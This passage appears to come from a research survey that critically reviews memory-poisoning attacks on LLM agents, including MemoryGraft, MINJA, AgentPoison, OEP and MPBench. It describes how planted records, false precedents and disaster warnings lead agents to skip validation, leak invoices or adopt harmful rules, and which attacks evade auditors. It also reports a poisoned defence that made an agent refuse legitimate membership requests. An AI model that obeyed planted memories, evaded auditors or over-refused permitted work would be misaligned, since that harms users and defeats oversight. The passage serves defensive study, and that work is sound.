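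The experiment shows that if someone asks for a shortcut, and a store contains ten records about shortcuts among a hundred about good practice, the search finds the shortcuts, as a working search should. This still has some bearing on security, because people do ask for things in a hurry, and a user who wants a report quickly hasn't agreed to a procedure that leaks data. The five requests that ask only for speed test that situation fairly, but because the results are pooled, nobody can tell how much those five contributed to the total.

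We can't assume the figure holds for neutral requests, which are what a trigger-free attack is supposed to work on. The agent would probably still retrieve planted records sometimes, since they deal with common subjects such as missing values and table formats. But those records would compete with sound records on the same subjects, without the advantage of a request that asks for haste. Testing this would need only the same store and twelve requests that don't mention speed or skipping anything.

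### Retrieval and changed behaviour

Srivastava and He report results only for retrieval, but they also claim that the agent acts on the records it retrieves. They write in the abstract that the agent "adopts the embedded unsafe patterns", and they repeat the claim with examples in the conclusion. Their results section gives no example of a task the agent carried out unsafely, and no behaviour rate, meaning the share of later tasks on which the agent does what the attacker intended.

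None of the ten planted records involves force-pushing code, which means overwriting a repository's shared history. Yet Srivastava and He write in the introduction that the agent was led to adopt patterns such as skipping tests or force-pushing. This may be a slip, since elsewhere in the paper they write about forcing a data pipeline to pass.

MemoryGraft's argument links retrieval to behaviour through the semantic imitation heuristic. The studies of agents that were not under attack give the heuristic some support, but they don't show how GPT-4o would respond to a planted shortcut.

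With about two planted and two genuine records per request, the agent would also often have read careful advice and a shortcut in the same prompt. It might follow the shortcut because the user asked for speed, follow the careful advice because it is the better answer, or do some of each. It might also readily reuse old results but refuse to upload a dataset to a stranger's server. A single behaviour rate would hide that difference, so separate rates for each kind of shortcut would be useful.

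In a different setting, a Stanford student project, *CS 224R Final Report*, found that an agent can often retrieve planted memories but rarely act on them. A trained attacker got planted memories into the top five search results in 96.5% of episodes, but on the strict measure it took over the agent's answer in only 8.83%. The agent could use tools to look up the true value, and it often saw the planted memory and still answered correctly. The project tested planted facts and small models, so the gap could be much smaller for procedures. An agent can look up whether a stored number is right, but it may have no way to look up whether a validation step was necessary.

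Later benchmarks separate the stages that MemoryGraft combines. Dash and colleagues measure the write rate, which is how often the attacker's instruction gets into memory, and the reuse rate, which is how often a successful write changes the agent's response in a later session. Multiplying the two gives the success rate of the whole attack. If half of all attempts were stored and 40% of those changed a later session, the attack would work in 20% of attempts. Dash and colleagues had a language model judge both stages and checked a random sample of its verdicts against human ones.

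*MemoryDojo* (2026) measures an attack's effects over a series of later sessions, excluding the one in which the attacker's content arrives. Its behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved at least once in those later sessions, and a second measure is the share of all later tasks affected. An attack that succeeds on one of twenty later tasks in every run would score 100% on the first measure and 5% on the second. Persistence, MemoryGraft's third aim, needs this kind of measurement, but Srivastava and He infer it from the fact that the memory store stays on disk until someone deletes it.

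The experiment also stopped too early to detect error propagation. If the agent imitated a shortcut from the planted records and stored it as a new success, that copy would remain after the ten planted records were removed.

### The stated limitations, and later uses of the attack

Srivastava and He acknowledge that they wrote a small number of records by hand, studied a single agent, and relied mainly on aggregate retrieval statistics. They suggest measuring how severe the agent's behaviour is and how stable it is over time. They also describe the setting as close to "white-box", because the attacker knows which documents and scripts the agent will read. An attacker who had to guess would do worse, but how much worse is unknown. They leave open whether planted records would spread between agents that share a memory, as agents do in many MetaGPT workflows.

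MemoryGraft does not list the wording of its twelve requests among its limitations. It also does not say outright that the experiments didn't measure behaviour, and its limitations section opens by saying that they show reliable "behavioral drift". The paper proposes two defences, signing the agent's own records and ranking risky records lower, but tests neither.

Some later descriptions of MemoryGraft present the untested part of the attack as a finding. Promptfoo, which publishes a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives an example in which a user asks an agent to validate and clean a new finance file. The agent retrieves a planted record, reasons that bypassing the checks worked last time, and skips them. The original experiment did not test neutral requests like this one, or whether the agent's behaviour changed.

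Researchers have been more careful, but they haven't rerun the twelve requests. *SkillPoison* (2026) uses MemoryGraft as a comparison for a different attack and keeps only its core principle, that the unsafe behaviour appears as a successful procedure in several verified tasks. The comparison leaves out the document, the code and the 110-record store, so its result can't confirm or contradict the 47.9% figure. Other researchers have retested MemoryGraft by looking at what agents do afterwards, which is also a different experiment.

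*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), a study of forged reasoning in agent memory, does not compare its success rates with MemoryGraft's, because the two attacks differ in target, threat model and measure of success. Its own test runs each task twice, once with an empty memory and once after the attack, and counts a success only if the agent acted safely the first time and did what the attacker wanted the second time. For MemoryGraft, a store with just the hundred sound records would be a better control than an empty one. It would separate the effect of the planted records from the effect of having any records in the prompt, and show how often GPT-4o takes the shortcut simply because the user asked for it.

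## Planted procedures compared with planted facts

Unlike many earlier attacks on stored text, MemoryGraft plants procedures instead of false statements and needs no trigger. These two differences are independent, because an attacker can plant either a fact or a procedure, with or without a trigger.

| What the attacker plants | Needs a trigger | Works on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Phantom, roughly | PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG, sleeper memory poisoning |
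| A procedure | AgentPoison | MemoryGraft |

MINJA doesn't fit neatly into any of the four boxes. It plants worked examples, so it belongs in the bottom row, but those examples contain a false fact. The examples take effect when a request contains a particular name or number that the victim would have used anyway.

### Attacks that plant facts

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up texts in a database before it answers a question. The attacker chooses a question and a wrong answer, such as Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI, and adds a few texts that support it, perhaps by editing Wikipedia. Each text must rank among the top search results for the question, and it must lead the model to give the wrong answer. Attacks on agent memory usually have to meet the same two conditions.

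When the attacker planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million texts, the model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the chosen questions in one dataset. The database's size offered little protection because the attacker knew the exact question and the planted texts only had to outrank the genuine texts about it. A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, an attack that plants only one text per question.

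Phantom adds a trigger to this kind of attack. According to Srivastava and He, it uses a single poisoned document, which can make the model refuse to answer or give a biased answer. Phantom only roughly fits the category of planted facts, since a hidden command in a document isn't really a fact.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false facts in the long-term memory of AI assistants, an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker hides text in a document, web page or code repository that the user asks the assistant to read. The text leads the assistant to save a made-up memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand of drinks. The memory has no effect until it seems relevant to a conversation, and no secret signal is needed to activate it.

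The study tested six models on 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. Of these, 500 were about preferences, beliefs and conversational behaviour, and 200 were about actions and tool use. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the memories about behaviour and 91.5% of those about actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively.

### Attacks that plant worked examples

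Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, planted examples that pair a request with a harmful response, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. Each planted request contains a computer-optimised trigger. When a later request contains the same trigger, the agent retrieves the planted examples and tends to follow them. Without the trigger, the agent's performance drops by less than 1%.

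Across a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent, the search retrieved planted examples in 82% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 63%. The abstract gives an "average attack success rate" above 80%, which seems to be the retrieval figure. Planted examples made up less than 0.1% of the store.

The attacker needs a lot of access, though. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add records to the store and inspect the embedding model, although the triggers also worked on other embedding models. Someone also has to put the trigger into the later request. The attack only loosely matches the bottom row of the table, because they poisoned knowledge databases as well as memories of past tasks, and a single action such as braking is a very short procedure.

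*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't need most of that access. The attacker sends queries as an ordinary user, and the attack requires only that the agent's users share one memory.

Suppose an attacker wants to harm patient A. Each planted example contains a normal question about patient A, followed by reasoning that falsely claims A's data is now stored under patient B and then looks up B's data. When someone later asks for A's prescription, the agent retrieves these examples, repeats the claim and returns B's prescription. Each example plants both a fact and a procedure, and the false fact makes the wrong steps look sensible.

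On average, the attack got its records into memory in 98.2% of attempts. When later requests mentioned the victim's name or number, the agents' responses contained the attacker's reasoning 76.8% of the time. This rate ranged from 57.0% for patient numbers to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

The shopping agent stored a record only when the user was satisfied with the result. MemoryGraft's code bypasses this kind of success check, but MINJA doesn't need to, because the attacker is the user who judges the results of the attacker's queries. The medical and question-answering agents stored every record.

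### How an ordinary task does the trigger's work

AgentPoison's trigger moves a request's embedding to a region that ordinary requests don't reach, where almost all the nearby records are planted examples, so the agent retrieves those. In a trigger-free attack, the planted record is already close to ordinary requests, so the user's own description of the task leads the agent to retrieve it.

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how much this depends on the task. They added 400 false memories to a store of harmless ones and started new sessions. Half the later requests were on a related topic and the rest were unrelated. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover the six assistant models.

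| Type of memory | Later request | Retrieved | Changed behaviour, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| About behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| About behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| About actions | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| About actions | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

A false memory is unlikely to affect an unrelated request, because the search rarely retrieves it and the model usually doesn't use it even if it reaches the prompt. An assistant that puts every memory in every prompt removes only the first of these barriers. The conference abstract of *Hidden in Memory* describes the 60–89% range as a share of successful injections, but in the paper's tables it is a share of the cases in which the memory had already reached the prompt.

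Pulipaka and colleagues also calculated how often the whole attack succeeded, including the write to memory. For related requests, it worked in 41.0–73.9% of cases with memories about behaviour and 3.0–66.0% with memories about actions. The 3.0% figure is presumably for Sonnet 4.6, which stored few memories about actions. For unrelated requests, the rate was never above 5%.

A trigger-free attack therefore isn't always active, and attacks differ in how many requests activate them. AgentPoison is activated by one optimised phrase, MINJA by any request about one patient or product, and PoisonedRAG by one question. MemoryGraft targets a whole type of task.

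A planted record with a broad target also competes with more of the genuine records in memory, which can push it out of the search results. Dong and colleagues tested this by varying the number of harmless queries from other users. On one set of patient records, MINJA's behaviour rate fell from 68.9% with 25 such queries to 31.1% with 100. They suggest that questions about different patients look so alike that the search has trouble finding the planted examples. But the rate stayed above 80% on a second set of medical data and on the shopping tasks.

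### Evidence to weigh and steps to perform

A planted fact and a planted procedure may reach the prompt through the same search, but the agent uses them differently. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to damage a company's supplier list. A planted fact might be that suppliers without a tax number have closed down. The agent still has to decide whether to delete their rows, mark them, or ask the user. It might also notice that one of these suppliers sent an invoice last week and conclude that the stored fact is wrong.

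A planted procedure could get the agent to delete the same rows without making any claim about the suppliers. It could also leave out the row count at the end. An agent that follows the shorter procedure has no false statement to check, and it would have to know what a careful job includes to notice the missing step.

On the other hand, a planted fact can affect more kinds of tasks than a planted procedure. If the agent believes that some suppliers have closed, this may affect how it pays bills, writes reports and answers emails, while a procedure for cleaning lists matters only when someone wants a list cleaned.

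Ding and colleagues classify a stored item by its actionability, meaning whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or an executable commitment. They trace the underlying distinction between facts and rules to Soar and ACT-R, two older computer models of human thinking. Those systems handled the two separately, retrieving facts by their activation, which decays over time, and selecting rules by their usefulness.

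Agents built on language models have no such separation between facts and procedures, because both end up as text in a prompt. A model can treat a stored procedure as only advice, or a stored fact as an order. How strongly each kind of content affects an agent therefore needs to be measured.

### When a fact works like a procedure

Planted procedures and planted facts are hard to separate. A false company policy, for example, looks like a fact about the company but works as an instruction to the agent. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network guide describes re-entering a password on an outside website as standard practice. The agent stores this as information about the network and may then send people to the attacker's site.

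User preferences can work the same way. In an example from *MemoryDojo*, an email falsely suggests that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the claim as a preference may forward every later invoice too.

The false memories about actions in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment are also of this mixed kind. All six models stored a smaller share of them than of the memories about behaviour. But once a related request had brought a memory into the prompt, four of the six models acted on it more often if it was about actions. GPT-5.4 did so 83% of the time, compared with 42% for memories about behaviour. Memories that tell an agent what to do may be harder to plant but more effective once planted. The differences may also come from the tests, which used conversations for one group and a simulated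 OpenClaw environment for the other.

### What MPBench measured

MPBench, the test set from Dash and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison. It has 3,240 cases in six classes, which cover work with files, email, calendars, Slack, web pages, scripts and skills. Each class has 600 cases except planted skills, which has 240:

- In an explicit command, text in a document or message tells the agent to save something.
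- A conditional command tells the agent to save something once the user gives a common reply such as "yes". The user's reply sets off the write, and the stored memory needs no trigger later.
- In repetition, the attacker states a claim several times so that it survives when the agent summarises a long session.
- A planted fact presents a false policy or user preference as ordinary information, with no command to save it.
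- A false precedent is a made-up record of a successful task, with the attacker's step among normal ones. This is a planted experience.
- For a planted skill, the agent reads or works through a task that includes the attacker's step, and turns the whole task into a skill.

Dash and colleagues ran the cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They measured the write rate after each task and the reuse rate in a new session that opened with a related request. They also used the cases to test prompt-injection detectors.

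The success rate of the whole attack is the write rate times the reuse rate. For planted facts on Hermes, this is 0.645 × 0.4212 = 0.272, or about 27%. The "both" columns below contain these products, which don't appear in the paper.

| Attack class | Hermes write (%) | Hermes reuse (%) | Hermes both (%) | OpenClaw write (%) | OpenClaw reuse (%) | OpenClaw both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
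| Explicit command | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 |
| Conditional command | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 |
| Repetition | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 |
| Planted fact | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 |
| False precedent | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 |
| Planted skill | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 | – | – | – |

OpenClaw has no results for planted skills because the tested release didn't create skills from its own work.

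Procedures were the stronger attack on OpenClaw but not on Hermes. On Hermes, planted facts and false precedents were about equally effective, with 163 and 156 successes out of 600, a difference that could easily be chance. Hermes stored more of the precedents, but it acted on a larger share of the facts it stored. On OpenClaw, false precedents succeeded about seven times as often as planted facts, mainly because the agent stored so few of the facts. Both classes did worse than conditional commands and repetition on both agents.

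Planted skills did better than facts and precedents on Hermes. The agent created a malicious skill in only 58% of cases, but it acted on most of the skills it created. The paper's examples of a false precedent and a planted skill are nearly the same text, a log of setting up a data pipeline. They differ mainly in whether the agent keeps the log as an experience or turns it into a skill. If these examples are typical of the full test set, turning a bad example into a skill may make the agent more likely to follow it.

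The skill result is somewhat uncertain, however. A write rate of 58.33% means that 140 of the 240 attempts produced a skill, but no whole number out of 140 gives a reuse rate of 61.67%. Using the nearest possible value, 86 out of 140, would hardly change the 36% obtained by multiplying the two rates. But that figure could be off by more if Dash and colleagues calculated the reuse rate from a different set of cases.

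The OpenClaw figures have a similar problem. A write rate of 18.25% would be 109.5 cases out of 600, so the agent can't have run on exactly the 600 explicit commands listed. If it ran on all 600 planted facts, the 0.5% is only about three successes.

The comparison also doesn't fully separate facts from procedures. Dash and colleagues counted a write only if the stored text contained the same instruction about behaviour as the attacker's, so even the planted facts told the agent what to do. Planting a false statement with no obvious consequence for action, such as a wrong founding date for a company, would be a different test.

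The follow-up requests were always related to the planted memory. Pulipaka and colleagues' results suggest that unrelated requests would have produced much lower reuse rates. The reuse rate also does not account for what the agent would have done with a clean memory. If the agent would sometimes have skipped a security check anyway, some of those cases may count as successful attacks.

For email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the planted text directly and labeled it as untrusted outside data. The label may have made the agent more careful than it would be in practice. But the agent also didn't have to find the text first, so the real rates could be higher or lower.

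### Why Hermes did worse than OpenClaw

Success depended more on the agent than on whether the planted entry was a fact or a precedent. Planted facts succeeded about 55 times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw, and false precedents about seven times as often. Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it, including the instructions each agent gives the model.

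Part of the explanation is what the agents store. Dash and colleagues describe Hermes as having far more permissive rules for saving information and a memory that is summarised sooner. This matters most for planted facts and false precedents, which contain no command to save anything, so the agent has to decide whether they are worth keeping. Hermes keeps them much more often.

The agents also read their memory differently. A false note in Hermes appears in the prompt of every session, while OpenClaw reads an old memory only if it chooses to search and the search finds that memory.

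The reuse rates therefore mean different things on the two agents. On Hermes, a planted fact in the notes was already in the model's context, so a reuse rate of 42% suggests that the model didn't act on it in more than half the cases. On OpenClaw, a low rate could mean that the model rejected the planted memory or that it never searched its memory. Dash and colleagues don't separate these possibilities. If OpenClaw was safer mainly because it seldom searched its memory, making it search more often could improve its work but also make it easier to attack.

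Hermes loads its skills only when they seem relevant, so automatic loading can't explain why planted skills had a higher reuse rate than facts or precedents. A skill may be easier to follow because the agent has already written it as instructions for future work, but MPBench doesn't test this.

Two agents are a small sample, and they differ in many ways. *MemoryDojo* offers a cleaner comparison because it runs the same tasks with five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, but the effects on later behaviour varied substantially. Some extract separate facts from a session, while others link notes or build a graph of people and things, so they can store the same planted text in quite different forms.

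The model also matters, but MPBench can't show this because it uses only one. When Pulipaka and colleagues moved models between setups, GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on OpenAI's assistant but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 remained fairly resistant to memories about actions even in the more permissive setups, and the researchers suggest this may come from its safety training.

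## Experiments that measured what agents did afterwards

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *OEP*, measured whether planted records change an agent's later work. The MemoryGraft experiment couldn't show this because it counted only search results. Wang, Lou and colleagues planted cases in an agent's history, let the agent learn from them, and then gave it hundreds of ordinary questions. One agent using GPT-4o solved 91% of maths problems with honest memory and 40% with poisoned memory.

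In Obsessive Experience Poisoning (OEP), the attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker can't edit the memory or the system prompt, and only submits accounts of tasks in conversation. The agent itself writes the harmful rule when it reflects, meaning that it reads its recent history and writes a general rule for future use.

### From an odd case to a general rule

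According to Wang and colleagues, each case combines a problem with unusual conditions, a solution that is right under those conditions but wrong for most other problems, and a warning that the usual approach leads to disaster. Without the warning, the case would be a clean experience, meaning a record that is correct for its own task but misleading on other tasks.

In an invented example, several people on one contact list share an office email address, so rows with repeated addresses should be kept. The account of this task also describes a clinic that once lost its patient records by deleting such rows. An agent that reflects on the account may write a rule never to delete repeated addresses, and then leave the duplicates in every customer file.

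Wang and colleagues model reflection as a choice between possible rules, in which each rule r gets a score:

Score(r) = A(r) + λR(r) + ηT(r) − γΩ(r).

A is the support for the rule in the recent cases, R is the harm the rule seems to prevent, T is the extra trust an agent gives to its own conclusions, and Ω is a penalty for complicated rules. The Greek letters in front of the terms set their weights. The probability of adopting a rule is proportional to exp(β × Score), so a larger β favours high scores more strongly. Many harmless rules fit an odd case equally well, so the attacker's rule is unlikely to win on support alone, but the warning raises its R.

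They didn't estimate any of these terms, so the formula summarizes their explanation but isn't evidence for it. If the formula is right, the attack should weaken without the warning, or when ordinary cases outnumber the planted ones.

The experiment used ten planted cases for each kind of task, eight of which describe an agent taking a standard or poor approach and getting a bad result. In Wang and colleagues' medical example, the agent concluded that it should favour the diagnosis with the worst possible outcome. It then chose dengue fever for a patient with chikungunya because dengue kills more often. A travel-booking agent learned to check the weather before every booking, and did so for an indoor business meeting.

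OEP therefore mostly plants failures. An agent that stores only successful tasks would have kept at most two of the ten cases. The printed travel cases report a hurricane and a blizzard as things that happened, although Wang and colleagues call the disasters hypothetical. The printed medical cases do fit that description, because they describe what would happen to the patient.

### Accuracy with honest and poisoned memory

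Wang and colleagues used 350 grade-school maths problems, 350 medical exam questions and 114 tasks that require tools. They tested a simple agent and one built with LangChain, a software library for agents, both on GPT-4o. They also added a reflective skill to OpenClaw and ran it on GPT-5.4. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Agent | Task | No memory | Honest memory | Poisoned memory |
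|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | Maths | 82.57 | 91.43 | 40.29 |
| Simple agent, GPT-4o | Medicine | 84.29 | 87.14 | 42.86 |
| LangChain, GPT-4o | Maths | 90.57 | 92.86 | 38.57 |
| LangChain, GPT-4o | Medicine | 83.71 | 85.71 | 44.86 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Maths | 96.00 | 98.86 | 28.57 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Medicine | 91.71 | 93.14 | 69.43 |

The poisoned agents did far worse than agents with no memory. On OpenClaw, poisoned memory lowered the maths score by 67 points, while honest memory raised it by about 3 points.

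On the tool tasks, the aim was to waste money and time. The simple agent's average number of steps rose from 1.18 to 2.87, and the text it processed or produced grew by almost half. Its accuracy fell from 98.25% to 86.84%.

Maths scores fell very sharply for problems this easy, and this fall is the hardest to explain. Wang and colleagues print example cases for medicine and tools but none for maths, so a reader can't see what rule made GPT-5.4 fail seven in ten problems it could otherwise solve.

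The comparison with honest memory isn't entirely fair either. Judging by the prompts in the appendix, the agent with honest memory received solved cases and an instruction to follow their methods, while the poisoned agent received a single rule and an instruction to review it before solving the problem. The reflection prompt also asked the model to act as a safety analyst reading incident reports and give the most important principle for avoiding similar failures, which encourages cautious, sweeping rules. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by using the same reflection prompt on honest cases.

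### What counted as a success for the attacker

For maths and medicine, the behaviour rate in this study is the share of all test questions on which the agent gave a wrong answer that it would not have given without the attack. With GPT-4o on maths, the rate was 59.14% (207 of 350 questions).

The LangChain agent's accuracy fell by 54.29 points, or 190 questions. The behaviour rate counts 17 more, probably questions that the agent already got wrong and now got wrong in a different way, since the definition doesn't exclude them. The fall in accuracy is therefore the better measure of the damage. The behaviour rate also doesn't show that the planted rule caused each error, because it counts any new wrong answer.

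On tool tasks, an attack counted as successful if the agent took an abnormal number of extra steps. The agent did so on 71.93% of tasks and still completed most of them.

Wang and colleagues separately had a model judge whether the agent's reflection contained the intended harmful rule. GPT-4o detected it in 77.43% of the maths reflections, and two other models detected it in 77.14% and 76.29% of the same reflections. Each percentage corresponds to a whole number of the 350 test questions, and the rates for the other tasks fit their numbers of questions too. The agent may therefore have written a new rule for each question. If so, the behaviour rate combines the chance that the rule forms with the chance that the agent follows it, and doesn't measure how often the agent follows one stored rule across hundreds of later requests.

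### How much the warning contributes

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the planted cases to find out which part caused the behaviour. The table gives the behaviour rates with GPT-4o, in percent.

| Contents of the planted cases | Maths | Medicine | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 8.86 | 5.26 | 7.02 |
| Problem and solution | 14.57 | 10.29 | 17.54 |
| Problem, solution and warning | 59.14 | 52.00 | 71.93 |

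On maths, adding the solution raised the rate by about 6 points, and adding the warning raised it by another 45. Wang and colleagues state that they kept the prompts the same across these variants, so these results partly address the worry about prompts. The small first increase also means that correct but unusual solutions did little harm by themselves, although the paper's subtitle presents them as the source of the danger.

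Wang and colleagues conclude that the severity of the warning exploits a model's aversion to loss, but their experiment doesn't isolate severity. In the printed medical cases, the part with the warning also names the answer that the case treats as right, so removing it takes away the correction as well as the severe warning. Testing the same correction with a mild consequence, or a severe warning attached to an ordinary problem, would have separated the two effects.

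Most of the effect remained without reflection, when agents read the planted cases directly and did not summarise them into a rule. The behaviour rate fell from 59.14% to 47.14% on maths, from 52.00% to 34.29% on medicine and from 71.93% to 64.91% on tools.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues had found that agents depend on full records and largely ignore scrambled or irrelevant lessons. The OEP results are consistent with this, because the planted rules were readable and on topic, though wrong. Such lessons can evidently do more harm than the cases they came from.

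### Few planted cases among many honest ones

An agent in real use would normally reflect on a mixture of cases from different users. When Wang and colleagues mixed planted cases with ordinary ones, the attack had only a slight effect if the share of planted cases was low. The effect grew faster than that share did, and was strongest when every case in the batch was planted.

The main results seem to come from batches that contained only planted cases. Wang and colleagues describe ten planted cases for each kind of task and mention no ordinary ones. An attacker could get such a batch if the agent reflects after every ten tasks and the attacker submits all ten. If the agent instead reflects once a day on 200 tasks from many people, ten planted cases are 5% of the batch.

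*MemoryDojo* used a different kind of test and found that poisoning affected later behaviour less in all five memory systems when the memory already held a long history of harmless conversations. Most of the difference arose after the poisoned content was written to memory, because more memories were competing to be retrieved. The attack still worked, and in three of the five systems it also seemed to impair recall of the harmless history.

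Harmless tasks that come after the poisoning may help less. Wang and colleagues measured the OEP behaviour rate after 10, 20 and 50 further ordinary queries, and on tool tasks the rate was still 72% after 50, about where it started. They attribute this to the high priority the agent gives to a rule about avoiding disaster. A simpler explanation is that their formula for updating memory only adds rules, so new experience doesn't remove the old rule. Fifty queries is also a short test compared with the thousands of tasks in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

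### MemoryGraft retested on maths problems

Wang and colleagues compared OEP with four earlier attacks on the same set of maths problems. The four included MemoryGraft, whose behaviour rate Srivastava and He hadn't measured. Wang's team tested each attack without a defence, with a filter that looks for openly malicious user input, and with a language model that audits both the input and the stored memories. The table gives behaviour rates in percent.

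| Attack | No defence | Input filter | Model as auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 97.71 | 3.43 | 3.71 |
| MINJA | 68.86 | 65.43 | 14.86 |
| OEP | 59.14 | 58.57 | 40.29 |
| MemoryGraft | 52.57 | 50.57 | 5.43 |
| AgentPoison | 46.29 | 48.86 | 5.71 |

Without a defence, the MemoryGraft records always got into memory, and the agent gave a new wrong answer to about half the questions. This supports the assumption that agents imitate planted successes, at least when the records are about solving maths problems.

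However, this test doesn't show whether GPT-4o would follow the original planted records. Maths word problems give an agent little opportunity to take the shortcuts in those records, such as skipping validation or reusing old results, and Wang and colleagues don't describe the advice in their adapted records. They also used a conversational memory, so the test left out the document and code that carried the records into the original store.

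The auditor result may be even harder to transfer to the original MemoryGraft records. The auditor could recognise a faulty maths method by working through it. Advice to reuse last week's results contains no such error and is sometimes good, so an auditor might let through more of these records than you would expect from the 5.43% figure.

OEP did much better than the others against the auditor, even though the auditor's prompt specifically mentions rules drawn from odd cases but presented as general principles. But Wang and colleagues don't report how many legitimate memories the auditor rejected, and a stricter auditor could presumably block more OEP memories by rejecting more memories of every kind.

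*SkillPoison*, which also proposes a rival attack, adapts both MemoryGraft and OEP to skill formation and uses a stricter definition of success. MemoryGraft scored between 12.20% and 55.14% and OEP between 0% and 20.52%, with MemoryGraft higher in all six settings. Both papers report that their own attack is strong, but they disagree about the order of the others, so the ranking probably depends a good deal on how each team adapted the attacks.

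### Are more capable models more vulnerable?

Wang and colleagues tested five models. They claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to OEP because such models follow instructions better and give more weight to warnings. The table gives the percentage of maths reflections that contained the harmful rule, and then the behaviour rate for each kind of task.

| Model | Harmful rule (maths) | Maths | Medicine | Tools |
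|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.71 | 30.57 | 29.71 | 30.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.57 | 53.14 | 43.71 | 66.67 |
| Qwen3-Max | 74.57 | 58.00 | 50.29 | 72.81 |
| GPT-4o | 77.43 | 59.14 | 52.00 | 71.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.00 | 60.29 | 52.57 | 71.05 |

GPT-4o-mini formed the harmful rule less often than the other models, and its behaviour rate was lower than theirs even relative to how often it formed the rule. But it is the only small model in the table, and the table shows no trend without it. GPT-4o is more than a year older than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Max and weaker on most tests of reasoning, yet it was more vulnerable than DeepSeek-V3.2 on all three tasks and about as vulnerable as Qwen3-Max.

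The OpenClaw results are also mixed. GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy on maths, and less on medicine, than GPT-4o did in either of the other agents. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger maths loss to GPT-5.4's better reflection and the smaller medical loss to OpenClaw's stricter safeguards. They changed the model and the agent software together, so neither explanation can be checked. The data support the narrower claim that a small model learned and applied the bad rule less than four larger ones did.

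### Tests on newer models

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each model formed a memory from a set of experiences and then recommended an action in a new situation. The study counted only questions that a model answered properly both without memory and with clean memory, so an error after poisoning shows that the model lost an ability it had.

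In scope poisoning, every experience is genuine, but the context around it changes so that a policy seems to apply more widely than it should. This led to the undesirable action on 46.9% to 71.3% of multiple-choice questions, depending on the model, and on 51.7% to 75.3% of free-response questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still gave the proper answer on 99.4% of questions inside the policy's original scope, but on only 26.7% of those outside it.

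Scope poisoning is the closest counterpart to OEP's clean experiences, and its definition includes no warning of disaster. Its rates are still far above the 14.57% that OEP reached on maths without its warnings, partly because Pan and colleagues chose questions on which the stretched policy gives a different answer from the proper one. Wang and colleagues used ordinary exam questions, to which the planted rule may often not have applied.

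Pan and colleagues also replaced some of the genuine records with fabricated ones, which is closer to planting an experience. Claude Sonnet 5 then took the undesirable action on 19.1% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 46.9% after scope poisoning. Gemini 3.7 Flash took it on 78.5% with fabricated records and 71.3% after scope poisoning. A model can therefore be fairly resistant to false records and still apply true ones too broadly.

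A third test used only genuine records and varied which ones were kept. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the proper answer on 28.8% of questions when it learned from the skewed selection and on 96.2% when it learned from the full set. This fits OEP's weak effect in mixed batches, because in both cases ordinary experience corrected the impression left by the unusual cases.

Pan and colleagues warn against reading the rates as a safety ranking, because each model has its own set of eligible questions. They measure what happens once an attacker has influenced the memory, but not how hard that would be.

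Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, found the same kind of overgeneralisation in a defence. The defence, SED, reviews an agent's past actions and writes a security rule when it finds a harmful episode. Noor and Jiang hid an instruction in content that a Slack agent would read, telling the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and SED correctly judged the episode harmful, but the rule it wrote could also cover ordinary membership changes.

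After one such harmful episode, which was real and not invented, the agent completed 18 of 50 legitimate requests (36%) to add or invite people. In the control runs, where SED had learned from a different attack, the agent completed all 50. In a second batch of poisoned runs, it completed 52%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every run in both batches had at least one failure. Performance on unrelated tasks didn't drop, and SED still blocked the original attack.

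This attack works only if the agent first obeys the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each obeyed it in none of 16 attempts, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash obeyed it in none of 16 attempts on banking tasks, so SED had no harmful episodes to learn from. These results are evidence against the idea that newer or more capable models are generally easier to poison, though Pulipaka and colleagues got false memories into Kimi-K2.6 at rates of up to 95%.

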